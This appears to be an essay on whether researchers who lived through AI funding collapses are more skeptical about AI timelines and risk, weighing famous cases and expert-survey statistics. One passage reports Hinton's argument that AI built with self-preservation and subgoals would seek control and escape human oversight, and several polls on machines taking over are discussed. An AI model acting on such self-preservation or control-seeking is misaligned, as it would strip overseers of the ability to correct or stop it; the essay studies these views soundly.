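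Mitchell was Hofstadter's doctoral student, and she opens her 2019 book by describing his growing fear about AI. They worked on the same program for making analogies and went through the same bust, but she did not come to share his fear. Their backgrounds are much more alike than those of researchers matched only by age.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who earned his doctorate in mathematics in 1963, is an even older example. In April 2023 he put twenty questions to ChatGPT. According to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, it made up the chapter structure of a novel, and Knuth concluded that it was learning "how to fake it". Three years later, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks, about routes that pass through every point of a network. "Shock! Shock!" he wrote at the start of *Claude's Cycles* (2026), adding that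 he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He called the result a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving.

Knuth's reaction, at 88, is evidence against the idea that old computer scientists can't accept good news about AI. It doesn't show much about the winters, because he was never an AI researcher and had no stake in the field's promises. He was also revising his view of what AI can do, and did not say he had become worried about it.

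### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The closest comparison is among Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. LeCun finished his doctorate in 1987 and then worked with Hinton in Toronto. Bengio entered graduate school just before the bust, finished his doctorate in 1991 and later worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories. When neural networks were out of favor again in the 2000s, all three belonged to a Canadian research program that Hinton directed from 2004 to 2013.

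They therefore spent years in the same unpopular area of research. For most of that time they were optimists whose colleagues distrusted large claims.

Before 2023, all three played down the danger. Hinton thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, and Bengio thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away. Both sharply shortened their estimates in 2023.

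In *AI Pioneer Hinton Warns Super-Intelligent AI Threatens Human Existence*, Hinton says his view changed when he realized that digital intelligence had something that made it "far superior" to the biological kind. The technical advantage he usually describes is that many identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which is far slower. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes a talk in which he put the chance of a catastrophe within twenty years at 20%.

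Bengio changed his mind after using ChatGPT and thinking about how quickly such systems were improving. Students had raised the danger with him earlier, and he had read Russell's book, but he had not taken either to heart. He suspects this was because he wanted to believe his life's work was good for the world. On the generational account, we would expect him to cite a fear of hype instead, though his explanation has the same weakness as Bundy's, since each man is reporting his own motives.

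LeCun warned about hype early in the deep-learning boom and has not changed his mind. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build world models. But he is not much of a capability skeptic. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which is a short timeline by the standards of most veterans.

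LeCun and Hinton disagree mainly about whether people can control superintelligent machines. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that LeCun expects people to be able to, because they will have built the machines. This matches LeCun's own argument that AI will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone gives it one. Hinton replies that designers will build in some form of self-preservation, because a useful robot must avoid damaging itself. He adds that the robot must also be able to set intermediate goals, and that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. He thinks it improbable, though perhaps possible, that people will keep such a machine under control.

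At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research posed an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it did not. All but Tegmark had started graduate school by the time of the expert-systems bust.

Their shared past might explain why Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all dismissed the danger for so long, if *Diary of a Doomer* is right about their motives. But it cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023 and LeCun did not. Their employers might explain that difference, since LeCun worked for Meta and Bengio for a university. However, Hinton spent ten years at Google before he began warning about AI, and he says he left because he was old.

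Three people are also too few to reveal a moderate effect. If 40% of researchers like these would be risk skeptics without any lean years, the chance of finding exactly one skeptic among three is 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² ≈ 0.43. If the lean years raised the rate to 60%, the chance would be 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.29. The split we see is therefore only one and a half times as likely if the lean years had no effect as it is if they had this one. The split does rule out the idea that living through such years always makes a researcher dismissive.

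### Bold veterans and younger skeptics

Some veterans never became cautious. Hans Moravec took his doctorate at Stanford in 1980, after watching DARPA tighten its grants, and then worked on robots that could barely cross a room. In 1988, as expert-system companies were failing, he published *Mind Children*, in which he argued that computers would match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades. He estimated how much computation a brain performs and extended the trend in what computers could do for the same price. He expected robots with the computing power of an insect to disappoint, so two decades of failure were little evidence against his forecast.

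Moravec thought that intelligent machines would replace people, but he regarded them as humanity's children and was not afraid of the outcome. LeCun is not alarmed either, though for very different reasons. A survey of veterans that measured only worry would count both as unconcerned.

Many skeptics did not work in AI during the boom or its collapse. Marcus received his doctorate in cognitive science in 1993 and came to AI from studying how children learn language. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He told AFP that generative AI is too flawed to transform the world. He still worries about the technology, though, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He also favors regulation.

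Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who finished his doctorate in 2010, took part in the survey that Dietterich refused and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" and that such "vague, hyped-up notions" distracted people from more urgent problems. His aversion to hype is the kind that treats a warning as hype, though he was a child during the bust.

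*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an argument much like Brooks's. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from building useful products and from the slower process of adopting them, and concludes that the economic effects will take decades. Kapoor, then a doctoral student, could not remember any AI winter. He came to his view by studying how electricity and other technologies had spread.

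### The cases side by side

The table groups the main cases by their views. The reasons are the ones they emphasize in public.

| Researcher | Doctorate | Slump or collapse they saw | View | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy | 1971 | Lighthill, then the 1980s bust | Superintelligence is a remote threat | Past hype; narrow systems |
| Brooks | 1981 | 1980s bust | AI will spread slowly | Past hype; engineering problems |
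| Dietterich | 1984 | 1980s bust | Extinction surveys are alarmist | Lack of careful analysis |
| LeCun | 1987 | Neural networks' lean years | People can control advanced AI | Designers choose its drives |
| Mitchell | 1990 | 1980s bust | Human-level AI is harder than it looks | Errors about intelligence |
| Etzioni | 1991 | 1980s bust | The danger is far off | No data |
| Wooldridge | 1992 | The slump after the bust | The singularity is doubtful | AI's record |
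| Hanson | 1997, social science | 1980s bust | The boom will end in a bust | Past booms; slow progress |
| Hofstadter | 1975, physics | 1980s bust | Worried | Rapid progress of language models |
| Hinton | 1978 | Lighthill; neural networks' lean years | Worried | Advantages of digital minds |
| Russell | 1986 | 1980s bust | Worried | Badly specified objectives |
| Bengio | 1991 | Neural networks' lean years | Worried | Shorter timeline |
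| Moravec | 1980 | DARPA cuts, then the 1980s bust | Bold and unafraid | Growth in computing power |
| Marcus | 1993 | The slump after the bust | Doubts language models, wants regulation | Technical flaws |

The table can't be used to estimate how common each view is among veteran researchers, because the people in it weren't chosen at random. They are famous partly for having strong opinions, and journalists like to pair someone who makes bold predictions with a skeptic. A veteran who is mildly concerned and busy with other things would probably not appear in the table.

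Bundy, Brooks and Hanson all use the memory of past booms to doubt that the present one will deliver what its promoters say, or as soon as they say. Each also gives reasons that don't depend on having lived through a bust. Only Bundy goes from the history of hype to dismissing the danger from AI, and he needs a separate argument about the nature of intelligence to do so.

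## Do more senior researchers expect human-level AI later?

Surveys have found no clear sign that AI researchers with longer careers expect human-level AI later. Unlike the famous veterans, the respondents were not picked for having strong opinions. But very few of them were in the field when a boom ended, so the surveys are a better test of whether the long slump made researchers skeptical than of whether the preceding collapse did.

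### The 2016 and 2019 surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted in the spring of 2016, 352 responded. The survey defined human-level AI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years.

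Grace and colleagues then tested which characteristics predicted a person's timeline. For each respondent, they took the number of years until the respondent thought human-level AI would be as likely as not. They regressed the logarithm of that number on seniority (years since starting a doctorate), citations, gender, the region of the respondent's undergraduate degree, and question format. The coefficient on seniority was 0.097 (standard error 0.131, p = 0.47).

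They had standardized the inputs, so 0.097 is the effect of one standard deviation of seniority. Because the outcome is a logarithm, it means timelines e^0.097 ≈ 1.10 times as long, or 10% longer. The 95% range around that estimate is wide:

0.097 ± 1.96 × 0.131 = −0.16 to +0.35

In other words, an extra standard deviation of seniority could go with a timeline anywhere from 15% shorter to 42% longer.

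*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run mostly in late 2019. It used an easier definition to meet, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. Among the 289 people in the regression, the coefficient on years since a first degree, a proxy for age, was −0.089, with a standard error of 0.077. Older respondents therefore expected a shorter wait for human-level AI, by about 9% per standard deviation of years since the degree, with a range from 21% shorter to 6% longer. Adding more controls changed the coefficient only to −0.070.

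Zhang and colleagues' figure is almost certainly per standard deviation too. With 289 respondents, the standard error for a standardized variable should be roughly the scatter in log timelines divided by √289, or 17. A standard error of 0.077 then implies a scatter of about 1.3, which means forecasts typically differ by a realistic factor of three or four. If the coefficient were per year of age, and ages had a standard deviation of eight years, the scatter would have to be about 10, and forecasts would typically differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

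The format of the question affected forecasts more than the respondent's age did. Some respondents gave the years by which human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave its probability by fixed dates. Both formats describe the same forecast, but in 2019 the first group's timelines were about 43% shorter.

### How large a gap could the surveys have missed?

Half of the 2016 respondents had careers of six years or less, so they entered the field in about 2010 or later. To count as a veteran, someone had to have started a doctorate at least 28 years before the survey, but the average career was 8.6 years. If career lengths follow an exponential distribution with that average, about 4% of respondents were veterans, or about ten of the 259 who answered the question about human-level AI.

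Ten people have little influence on a line fitted through everyone. Suppose that veterans' timelines differ from other people's, and that seniority makes no difference among the rest. The regression should then give a coefficient of about

(share of veterans) × (their average seniority, in standard deviations above the mean) × ln(ratio of their timelines to other people's).

If career lengths are exponentially distributed, the veterans' careers average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. If veterans expected human-level AI to take twice as long as everyone else expected, the coefficient would be 0.0385 × 3.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.09, close to the 0.10 that Grace and colleagues found.

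The table gives the same calculation for other hypothetical gaps. For 2019 it assumes an average of ten years since the first degree, because the respondents' mean year of graduation was about 2009.

| If this were the true pattern | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' timelines are 50% longer | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Veterans' timelines are twice as long | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Timelines of all who entered before 2000 are 50% longer | +0.12 | +0.11 |
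| Timelines of all who entered before 2000 are twice as long | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| **Coefficient found (95% range)** | +0.10 (−0.16 to +0.35) | −0.09 (−0.24 to +0.06) |

The 2016 survey is compatible with every row, so it is very weak evidence against the generational account. It is accurate to say that the survey found "no effect of seniority", but readers could easily infer too much from that.

The 2019 survey is more informative. Its range stops at +0.06, which counts against the idea that veterans' timelines were twice as long, though the sample would have included only about a dozen veterans. If there were only six, even a doubling could have gone undetected. The survey is stronger evidence against a gap between researchers who entered the field before 2000 and those who entered later, because the earlier group would include about forty respondents.

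If people average what they have lived through, we should expect that second gap. Under the weighting used earlier for AI researchers, someone who entered in 1990 would have had a weighted experience of about zero at the start of 2019, compared with +1.00 for someone who entered in 2012. If such a difference in experience had much effect on timelines, the 2019 estimate should reflect it, but that estimate points slightly the other way.

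### The veterans who are missing

Senior researchers were less likely to answer the surveys. In 2016, Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of researchers who had ignored the invitation. These non-respondents averaged 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had about 65% more citations. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents.

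This would bias the result only if the senior researchers who declined had different views from those who took part, as some probably did. Thomas Dietterich, for example, refused to take part in a large survey of this kind because he thought its questions alarmist. The absence of veterans like him would make senior researchers look less skeptical. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about later rounds of the survey, Grace writes that a few people decline because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested they might be 10% of nonrespondents, but Grace thinks that unlikely. The invitations also described the topic vaguely, so most people would have had to open the survey to find something to object to.

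A more serious gap is that researchers were not invited if they had left AI or had stopped publishing at the chosen conferences. Someone who built expert systems in 1985 and had a paper at a machine-learning conference in 2015 had survived the bust and changed methods, and so has more reason than most to think that AI recovers from its failures.

The choice of conferences seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues compare their result with that of Toby Walsh, who asked a broader group a nearly identical question in a 2017 survey. The median year for a 50% chance was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists, 2061 among his AI experts, and 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in Grace's survey. Differences of four to eight years are small for forecasts this uncertain.

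### Age, year of entry and year of survey

Even a survey with many veterans could not easily show why they differed from younger researchers. In any one year, the researchers who entered the field earliest have also worked in it longest and are usually the oldest. A gap between the groups could therefore come from early-career experiences or from changes that every researcher goes through with time.

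The difficulty is partly algebraic. Let A be the number of years someone has been in the field, P the year of the survey and C the year of entry. Suppose each has a steady effect on the log of that person's timeline:

log timeline = αA + πP + γC (plus a constant).

But the year of entry is just the survey year minus the length of the career, so C = P − A. Substituting this gives

log timeline = (α − γ)A + (π + γ)P.

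In a single survey P is the same for everyone, so only α − γ can be estimated. The generational account implies that people who entered earlier have longer timelines, so γ should be negative and α − γ should be positive. An estimate near zero could mean that neither effect exists or that the two cancel. Researchers might come to expect human-level AI sooner as they age, for example because they would like to live to see it, and this could hide a real effect of having entered early. A clearly positive estimate would be just as ambiguous, because people in any field might become more cautious as they age.

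Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents and matched the answers of 49 of them across the two surveys, using the original definition of human-level AI both times. This group's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The date from fresh samples of conference authors moved only from 2058 to 2060.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that people become more skeptical as they gain experience. The change in the panel was not statistically significant, and it depended on the format of the question. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance of human-level AI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median time until a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, so their expected date moved slightly closer. The new sample in 2019 also used the easier definition, which may have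 kept its forecast from moving later.

Even a larger panel could not separate α, π and γ. When the same people answer again, C is fixed and both A and P go up, so their answers change by α + π a year. When a fresh sample has the same mix of career lengths as the old one, A is fixed and both P and C go up, so its answers change by π + γ. These changes differ by α − γ, which a single survey already estimates. Taken at face value, the panel implies that timelines grow by about 7% for each additional year in the field, which would nearly quadruple them over twenty years. Neither regression shows anything close to that, which is another reason to treat the panel's shift as mostly noise.

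A sudden break in skepticism between entry years is easier to identify than a steady slope, because a gradual effect of aging could not produce it. If people who entered the field in 1986 were much more skeptical than people who entered in 1990, the jump would stay at the same year of entry in every later survey, even as respondents aged. Finding such a break would take a few hundred respondents who entered before 1988 and a few hundred who entered after, but these surveys have perhaps a dozen from before.

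### Surveys after ChatGPT

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a much larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 responses from authors at six conferences and journals, including two that cover AI as a whole. Using the 2016 definition, they got a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put the date at 2060, so it moved by thirteen years in a single eventful year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The year in which researchers answer clearly affects their timelines a great deal, whether or not the year they entered the field does.

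Time in the field again had no significant effect on timelines. Although the survey was large, this comparison covers only 208 people, in four groups of 36 to 65. The median respondent had also worked in their area of AI for only five years. If career lengths follow an exponential distribution here too, the most senior quarter starts at about ten years and includes people who entered in 2013, after deep learning had taken off. Comparing that quarter with the rest therefore can't reveal much about the effect of the 1987 bust.

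The survey does show a modest difference by seniority in views about danger. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction. The share was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their field, 51.4% with at least ten, and 48.0% with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is fair when seniority is measured by doctoral date, since the share was 54.7% among those who had started a doctorate by 2003. The decline with time in the field looks more like a real difference, though the groups overlap and the published comparison does not give their sizes.

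If the decline is real, veterans probably can't explain all of it. Each group includes everyone with a longer career, so veterans are in all of them. But if career lengths tail off exponentially, veterans made up less than 2% of the respondents with at least five years in their field. Even if none of them had seen at least a 5% chance of disaster, they would have lowered that group's share by less than one point, and the share was more than three points below the overall figure. Some of the decline therefore seems to come from people who entered the field after the bust had begun. Even in the most senior group, close to half saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, so dismissing the danger was not the standard view among experienced researchers.

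Robin Hanson informally polled experienced researchers, whose answers implied another two to four centuries of work to reach human-level AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked a similar question, about what fraction of the distance to human-level ability respondents' areas had covered since they started working in them. Extending each person's rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years. The two groups were judging different periods, and most of the 2023 respondents had seen only the boom. People who extrapolate from their own careers can therefore disagree widely even if none of them has a settled attitude toward hype.

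More recent surveys have so far added little about career stage. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. It tested whether respondents' biggest worry about AI varied with gender, sector, optimism, opinions of the public, and belief that human-level AI is inevitable, but it did not test age or career stage. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, ran another in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as forthcoming.

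O'Donovan and colleagues' results do show that some working researchers dislike hype. Hype was the main worry of 5.1%, and existential risk of only 3%. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI "or else see it as an evil in and of itself", treating enthusiasm and alarm as the same mistake. All the researchers invited had posted a paper between 2020 and early 2024, so the respondents were active during the boom. However, the analysis included only about 4% of those invited, and the question asked for people's single biggest worry, so we can't tell how many also worry about something else.

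### The gap between Asia and North America

The largest difference in the 2016 survey was between regions. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave human-level AI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. In the regression, North American-educated respondents' timelines were 2.9 times as long as those of otherwise similar Asian-educated respondents, with a range from about 1.9 to 4.3. The survey was therefore large enough to detect a large difference between groups of this size.

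The generational account predicts roughly this pattern, since parts of Asia, such as South Korea, escaped the bust of the late 1980s.

Later surveys also found a regional gap, but a smaller one. In 2023, Asian-educated respondents expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, the coefficient for Asia relative to North America was −0.472, which means timelines about 38% shorter (e^−0.472 ≈ 0.62). They report 49%, seemingly because they read a coefficient from another version of the regression, −0.495, directly as a percentage. They also warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested. Their warning is less of a concern for the regional difference, because several separate surveys have found it.

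It is much less clear that AI winters caused the gap between North American and Asian respondents. Half of the 2016 respondents had worked in the field for six years or less, so most of the North Americans could not remember the 1980s bust any better than the Asians could. If the winters explain the gap, the North Americans must have learned to distrust grand claims from older colleagues, such as supervisors and reviewers in American departments. But many of the Asian-educated respondents had the same older colleagues and should have learned the same distrust. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia and only 12% worked there, so at least two-thirds of the Asian-educated group had moved elsewhere.

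Asia is also a poor proxy for places that had no AI winter, because Japan had one of the most ambitious AI programs of the 1980s and one of the most public disappointments. Comparing Japanese-educated researchers with Korean-educated ones would be a better test, but the published results group them together.

The gap also varies from one question to another. In 2016, the Asian-educated group expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10.2 years, and the North Americans in 10.6. For surgeons the figures were 31 and 41 years, and for the automation of every occupation they were 104 and 169. For the automation of AI research itself they were 109 and 124, a difference of only 13%, while European-educated respondents gave the earliest date, at 80 years. Hype aversion could explain the first three results, if North Americans resist the grander claims most. It fits less well with the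 fourth, because automating AI research is about as grand a claim as any in the survey.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Countries differ in public attitudes to technology, in how people use probabilities, and in how they understand a phrase like "every task". Researchers who move abroad to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, and they make up a larger share of the Asian-educated group than of the American one. Regional differences are less consistent on questions about danger. In 2023, the Asian-educated group's median chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. But on a question about "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI, the median was 5% for respondents from both Asia and North America.

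## Are groups of older researchers less worried about AI risk?

Polls of eminent researchers, which can reach some of the veterans the large surveys mostly missed, give little sign that older groups are less worried about AI. In the best comparison, senior researchers were much less worried than people at a conference on human-level AI, but about as worried as other technical researchers. All these polls compare whole groups, which differ in many ways besides age, and several measured only when respondents expected powerful AI to arrive.

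### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest poll was taken in 1972, just before the Lighthill report came out. Michie (1973) summarized answers from 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. His article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, appeared in Nature in February 1973 and lists Lighthill's report as forthcoming. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

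About half of these respondents therefore dismissed the danger before the funding collapse that supposedly led researchers to dismiss it. The article doesn't include the number of people who answered the question or how large a risk counted as "substantial".

The poll also asked when a computer would show intelligence at an adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results as percentages: 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people, with five of the 67 not answering. If so, about 60% of those who answered expected human-level AI within fifty years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* similarly describes the respondents as roughly divided between twenty years, fifty years and longer.

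In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) found from archives that Michie had used the same questionnaire in June 1972 at a meeting on Lake Como in Italy. Ten men attended, nearly all from machine-intelligence research. They listed dangers including losing control of systems too complex to understand and giving tools to "political megalomaniacs". Yet the conclusion they signed proposed no action, because the technology needed more time to develop.

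Powell thinks the claim that it was too early was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding. Michie had planned a meeting about threats from AI, but he widened the agenda to include benefits as Lighthill's review put his laboratory at risk. Powell infers the connection from the timing, and the explanation doesn't apply to everyone. John McCarthy, who also wanted to wait, expected AI to help people work out the consequences of different policies.

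If Powell is right about Michie, the threat to his funding changed how he presented the danger but didn't persuade him that it was small. Michie lost more from the Lighthill report than almost anyone, but he later requested £4,000 for a two-year study of AI's social implications. He also tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and each time failed to find enough money and participants. The colleagues who lost interest had been hurt less by the report than he had.

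### The Dartmouth anniversary poll of 2006

By 2006, expectations for human-level AI looked much lower. That year, Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave the field its name. Participants voted on multiple-choice questions, and Müller and Bostrom later obtained some of the results from the organizers. When asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of the 123 people who answered (41%) said it would take more than fifty years, and another 50 said it would never happen. Only 23 (19%) expected it within fifty years, compared with about 60% in Michie's poll.

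The wording probably accounts for part of this drop. It echoes the conjecture in the original workshop proposal that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, quoted in Moor (2006), *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*. "Every other aspect" is a harder standard than adult-level intelligence, and someone who thinks machines will never have a sense of humor might answer "never". On another question at the conference, about when people would understand the brain's organization well enough to simulate human thought, only 14% answered "never". The published results of the 1972 poll have no "never" category.

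All the living participants of the 1956 workshop came, but the audience also included younger researchers. In the conference program, Dartmouth College (2006) thanked DARPA for paying for twenty-five young postdoctoral researchers. Younger scientists and postdocs gave most of the presentations, according to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006).

If all twenty-five postdocs voted on the question, the number of "never" votes among the other 98 voters could range from 25 (26%), if every postdoc said "never", to 50 (51%), if none did. The poll therefore doesn't show whether older participants were more doubtful than younger ones. A drop in expectations across the whole field would produce the same totals, and it would be unsurprising after two decades of slump, since a thirty-year-old postdoc in 2006 had never seen AI in high standing.

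The poll also says little about risk. None of the three questions that Müller and Bostrom reproduce asks whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The most explicit collective dismissal of AI risk came from a panel that the AAAI convened in 2008 to consider AI's long-term future. AAAI lists twenty-five members, counting the two chairs. They included veterans such as David Waltz, who earned his doctorate in 1972, and Thomas Dietterich, but also researchers such as Andrew Ng and David Parkes, who had finished their doctorates only in the early 2000s.

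In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup that discussed these questions wanted to tell the public that such "radical outcomes" were unlikely and to turn attention to shorter-term problems.

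The panelists still agreed that researchers should look for better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, to help judge how likely it was. The panel also took some other dangers seriously, including malicious software that could learn about its victims and secretly act against them.

Horvitz and Selman write that AI scientists openly called the field's progress "somewhat disappointing" given earlier hopes, but they do not mention AI winters or lost funding. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman stress that the biologists faced an urgent problem because they had recently learned to modify genetic material, whereas AI was advancing gradually. A younger researcher like Ng could have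 reached that judgment as easily as an older one like Waltz.

The panel considered the field's public image, and some members thought that people outside AI felt an urgency about the "singularity" that the science did not justify. This looks like hype aversion, and the group was of mixed ages. Because the chairs published a consensus and no votes, we can't tell whether older and younger members disagreed.

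### The most-cited authors and three other groups

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that allows a more direct comparison. They asked respondents to assume that machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would exist at some point. Each respondent then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Because respondents had to assume such machines would exist, their answers measure risk skepticism separately from capability skepticism.

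| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2050 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% | 2050 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% | 2048 |
| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% | 2040 |

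The kind of work respondents did seems to have affected their answers more than their age did. The most-cited authors, who were senior and older than the average academic, gave 8%. Members of the Greek association, who had to be published AI researchers but did not have to be senior, gave a similar 6%. Both groups did mostly technical work on AI. Comparing only the most-cited authors with the 24% at the conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) would suggest a generation gap.

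The AGI conference attracted people who believed the field should return to building general intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom had organized a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI alongside it. Many respondents had therefore just spent several days among people who took both the technology and its dangers seriously. They also had more reason to fear machines, because they expected faster progress after human-level AI. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years of that point was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors and 55% among the Greek researchers.

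The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Without that group, the survey's average figure for existential catastrophe would be about 12% instead of 18%.

The philosophy conference is a useful test of whether distrust of hype leads to skepticism about risk. Müller and Bostrom describe its participants as mostly theoretical and often critical of "large claims for easy progress in AI". Yet they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18% on average, more than twice the figure for the most-cited authors. People can evidently distrust promises about AI and still worry about what it would do if it arrived. However, the average leaves out some of the firmest critics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker who refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire".

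The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of age. Müller and Bostrom's article doesn't give the spread of answers to this question, but suppose it had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference between the most-cited authors and the Greek researchers would then be

2 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1/29 + 1/26) ≈ 2 ± 11 points.

The same calculation gives a difference of about 16 ± 9 points between the AGI group and the most-cited authors, so that gap is probably real. The Greek comparison has other flaws, because some of the respondents may have been veterans and only a tenth of the association's members replied. Still, the senior group considered catastrophe slightly more likely than the Greek researchers did. Its median date for a 90% chance of human-level AI was also earlier, at 2070 compared with 2093.

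### The poll of AAAI Fellows

In 2016, Oren Etzioni polled another senior group, the AAAI's elected Fellows, who usually have at least ten years of sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The AAAI sent one anonymous question to 193 Fellows that March. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied:

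| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni presented this in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than twenty-five years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted 92.5% of the Fellows as disagreeing with Bostrom.

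Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale University, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the question did not mention a threat. They pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and that Bostrom did not claim superintelligence was imminent either, so by Etzioni's reasoning neither Russell nor Bostrom thought it was a threat. They added that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

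They also point to the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who did answer a question about harm. More than half of them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. Those effects include outcomes well short of extinction, but the answers are hard to describe as a lack of concern.

Etzioni didn't address the point about timing in his published response. He agreed that scientists should judge claims about risk on data, said that his poll had provided some, and apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

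Dafoe and Russell are right about what the poll measured. Only the twenty Fellows who answered "never" gave an answer that rules out danger from superintelligence. The other sixty may have held any view about risk. The poll can't establish a generation gap in timelines either, because Etzioni did not ask younger researchers the same question. At the Dartmouth conference, where the audience was mixed, 41% had said "never" about machines that merely *match* human intelligence. The different wording makes the two figures hard to compare, but they give no reason to think older researchers were the most skeptical.

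### AAAI's 2025 survey

The AAAI's next big study of AI's future, which its panel worked on between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, included a survey of its whole community. The survey received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported the best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

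The AAAI describes respondents by affiliation, region and student status, but not by age, and its figure of 76% doubting scaling covers everyone who answered. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer, so the figure may not represent all 475 of them. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, for example. If students made up a fifth of those who answered the scaling question, anywhere from none to all of them could have doubted scaling, and the share among the others would be between 70% and 95%.

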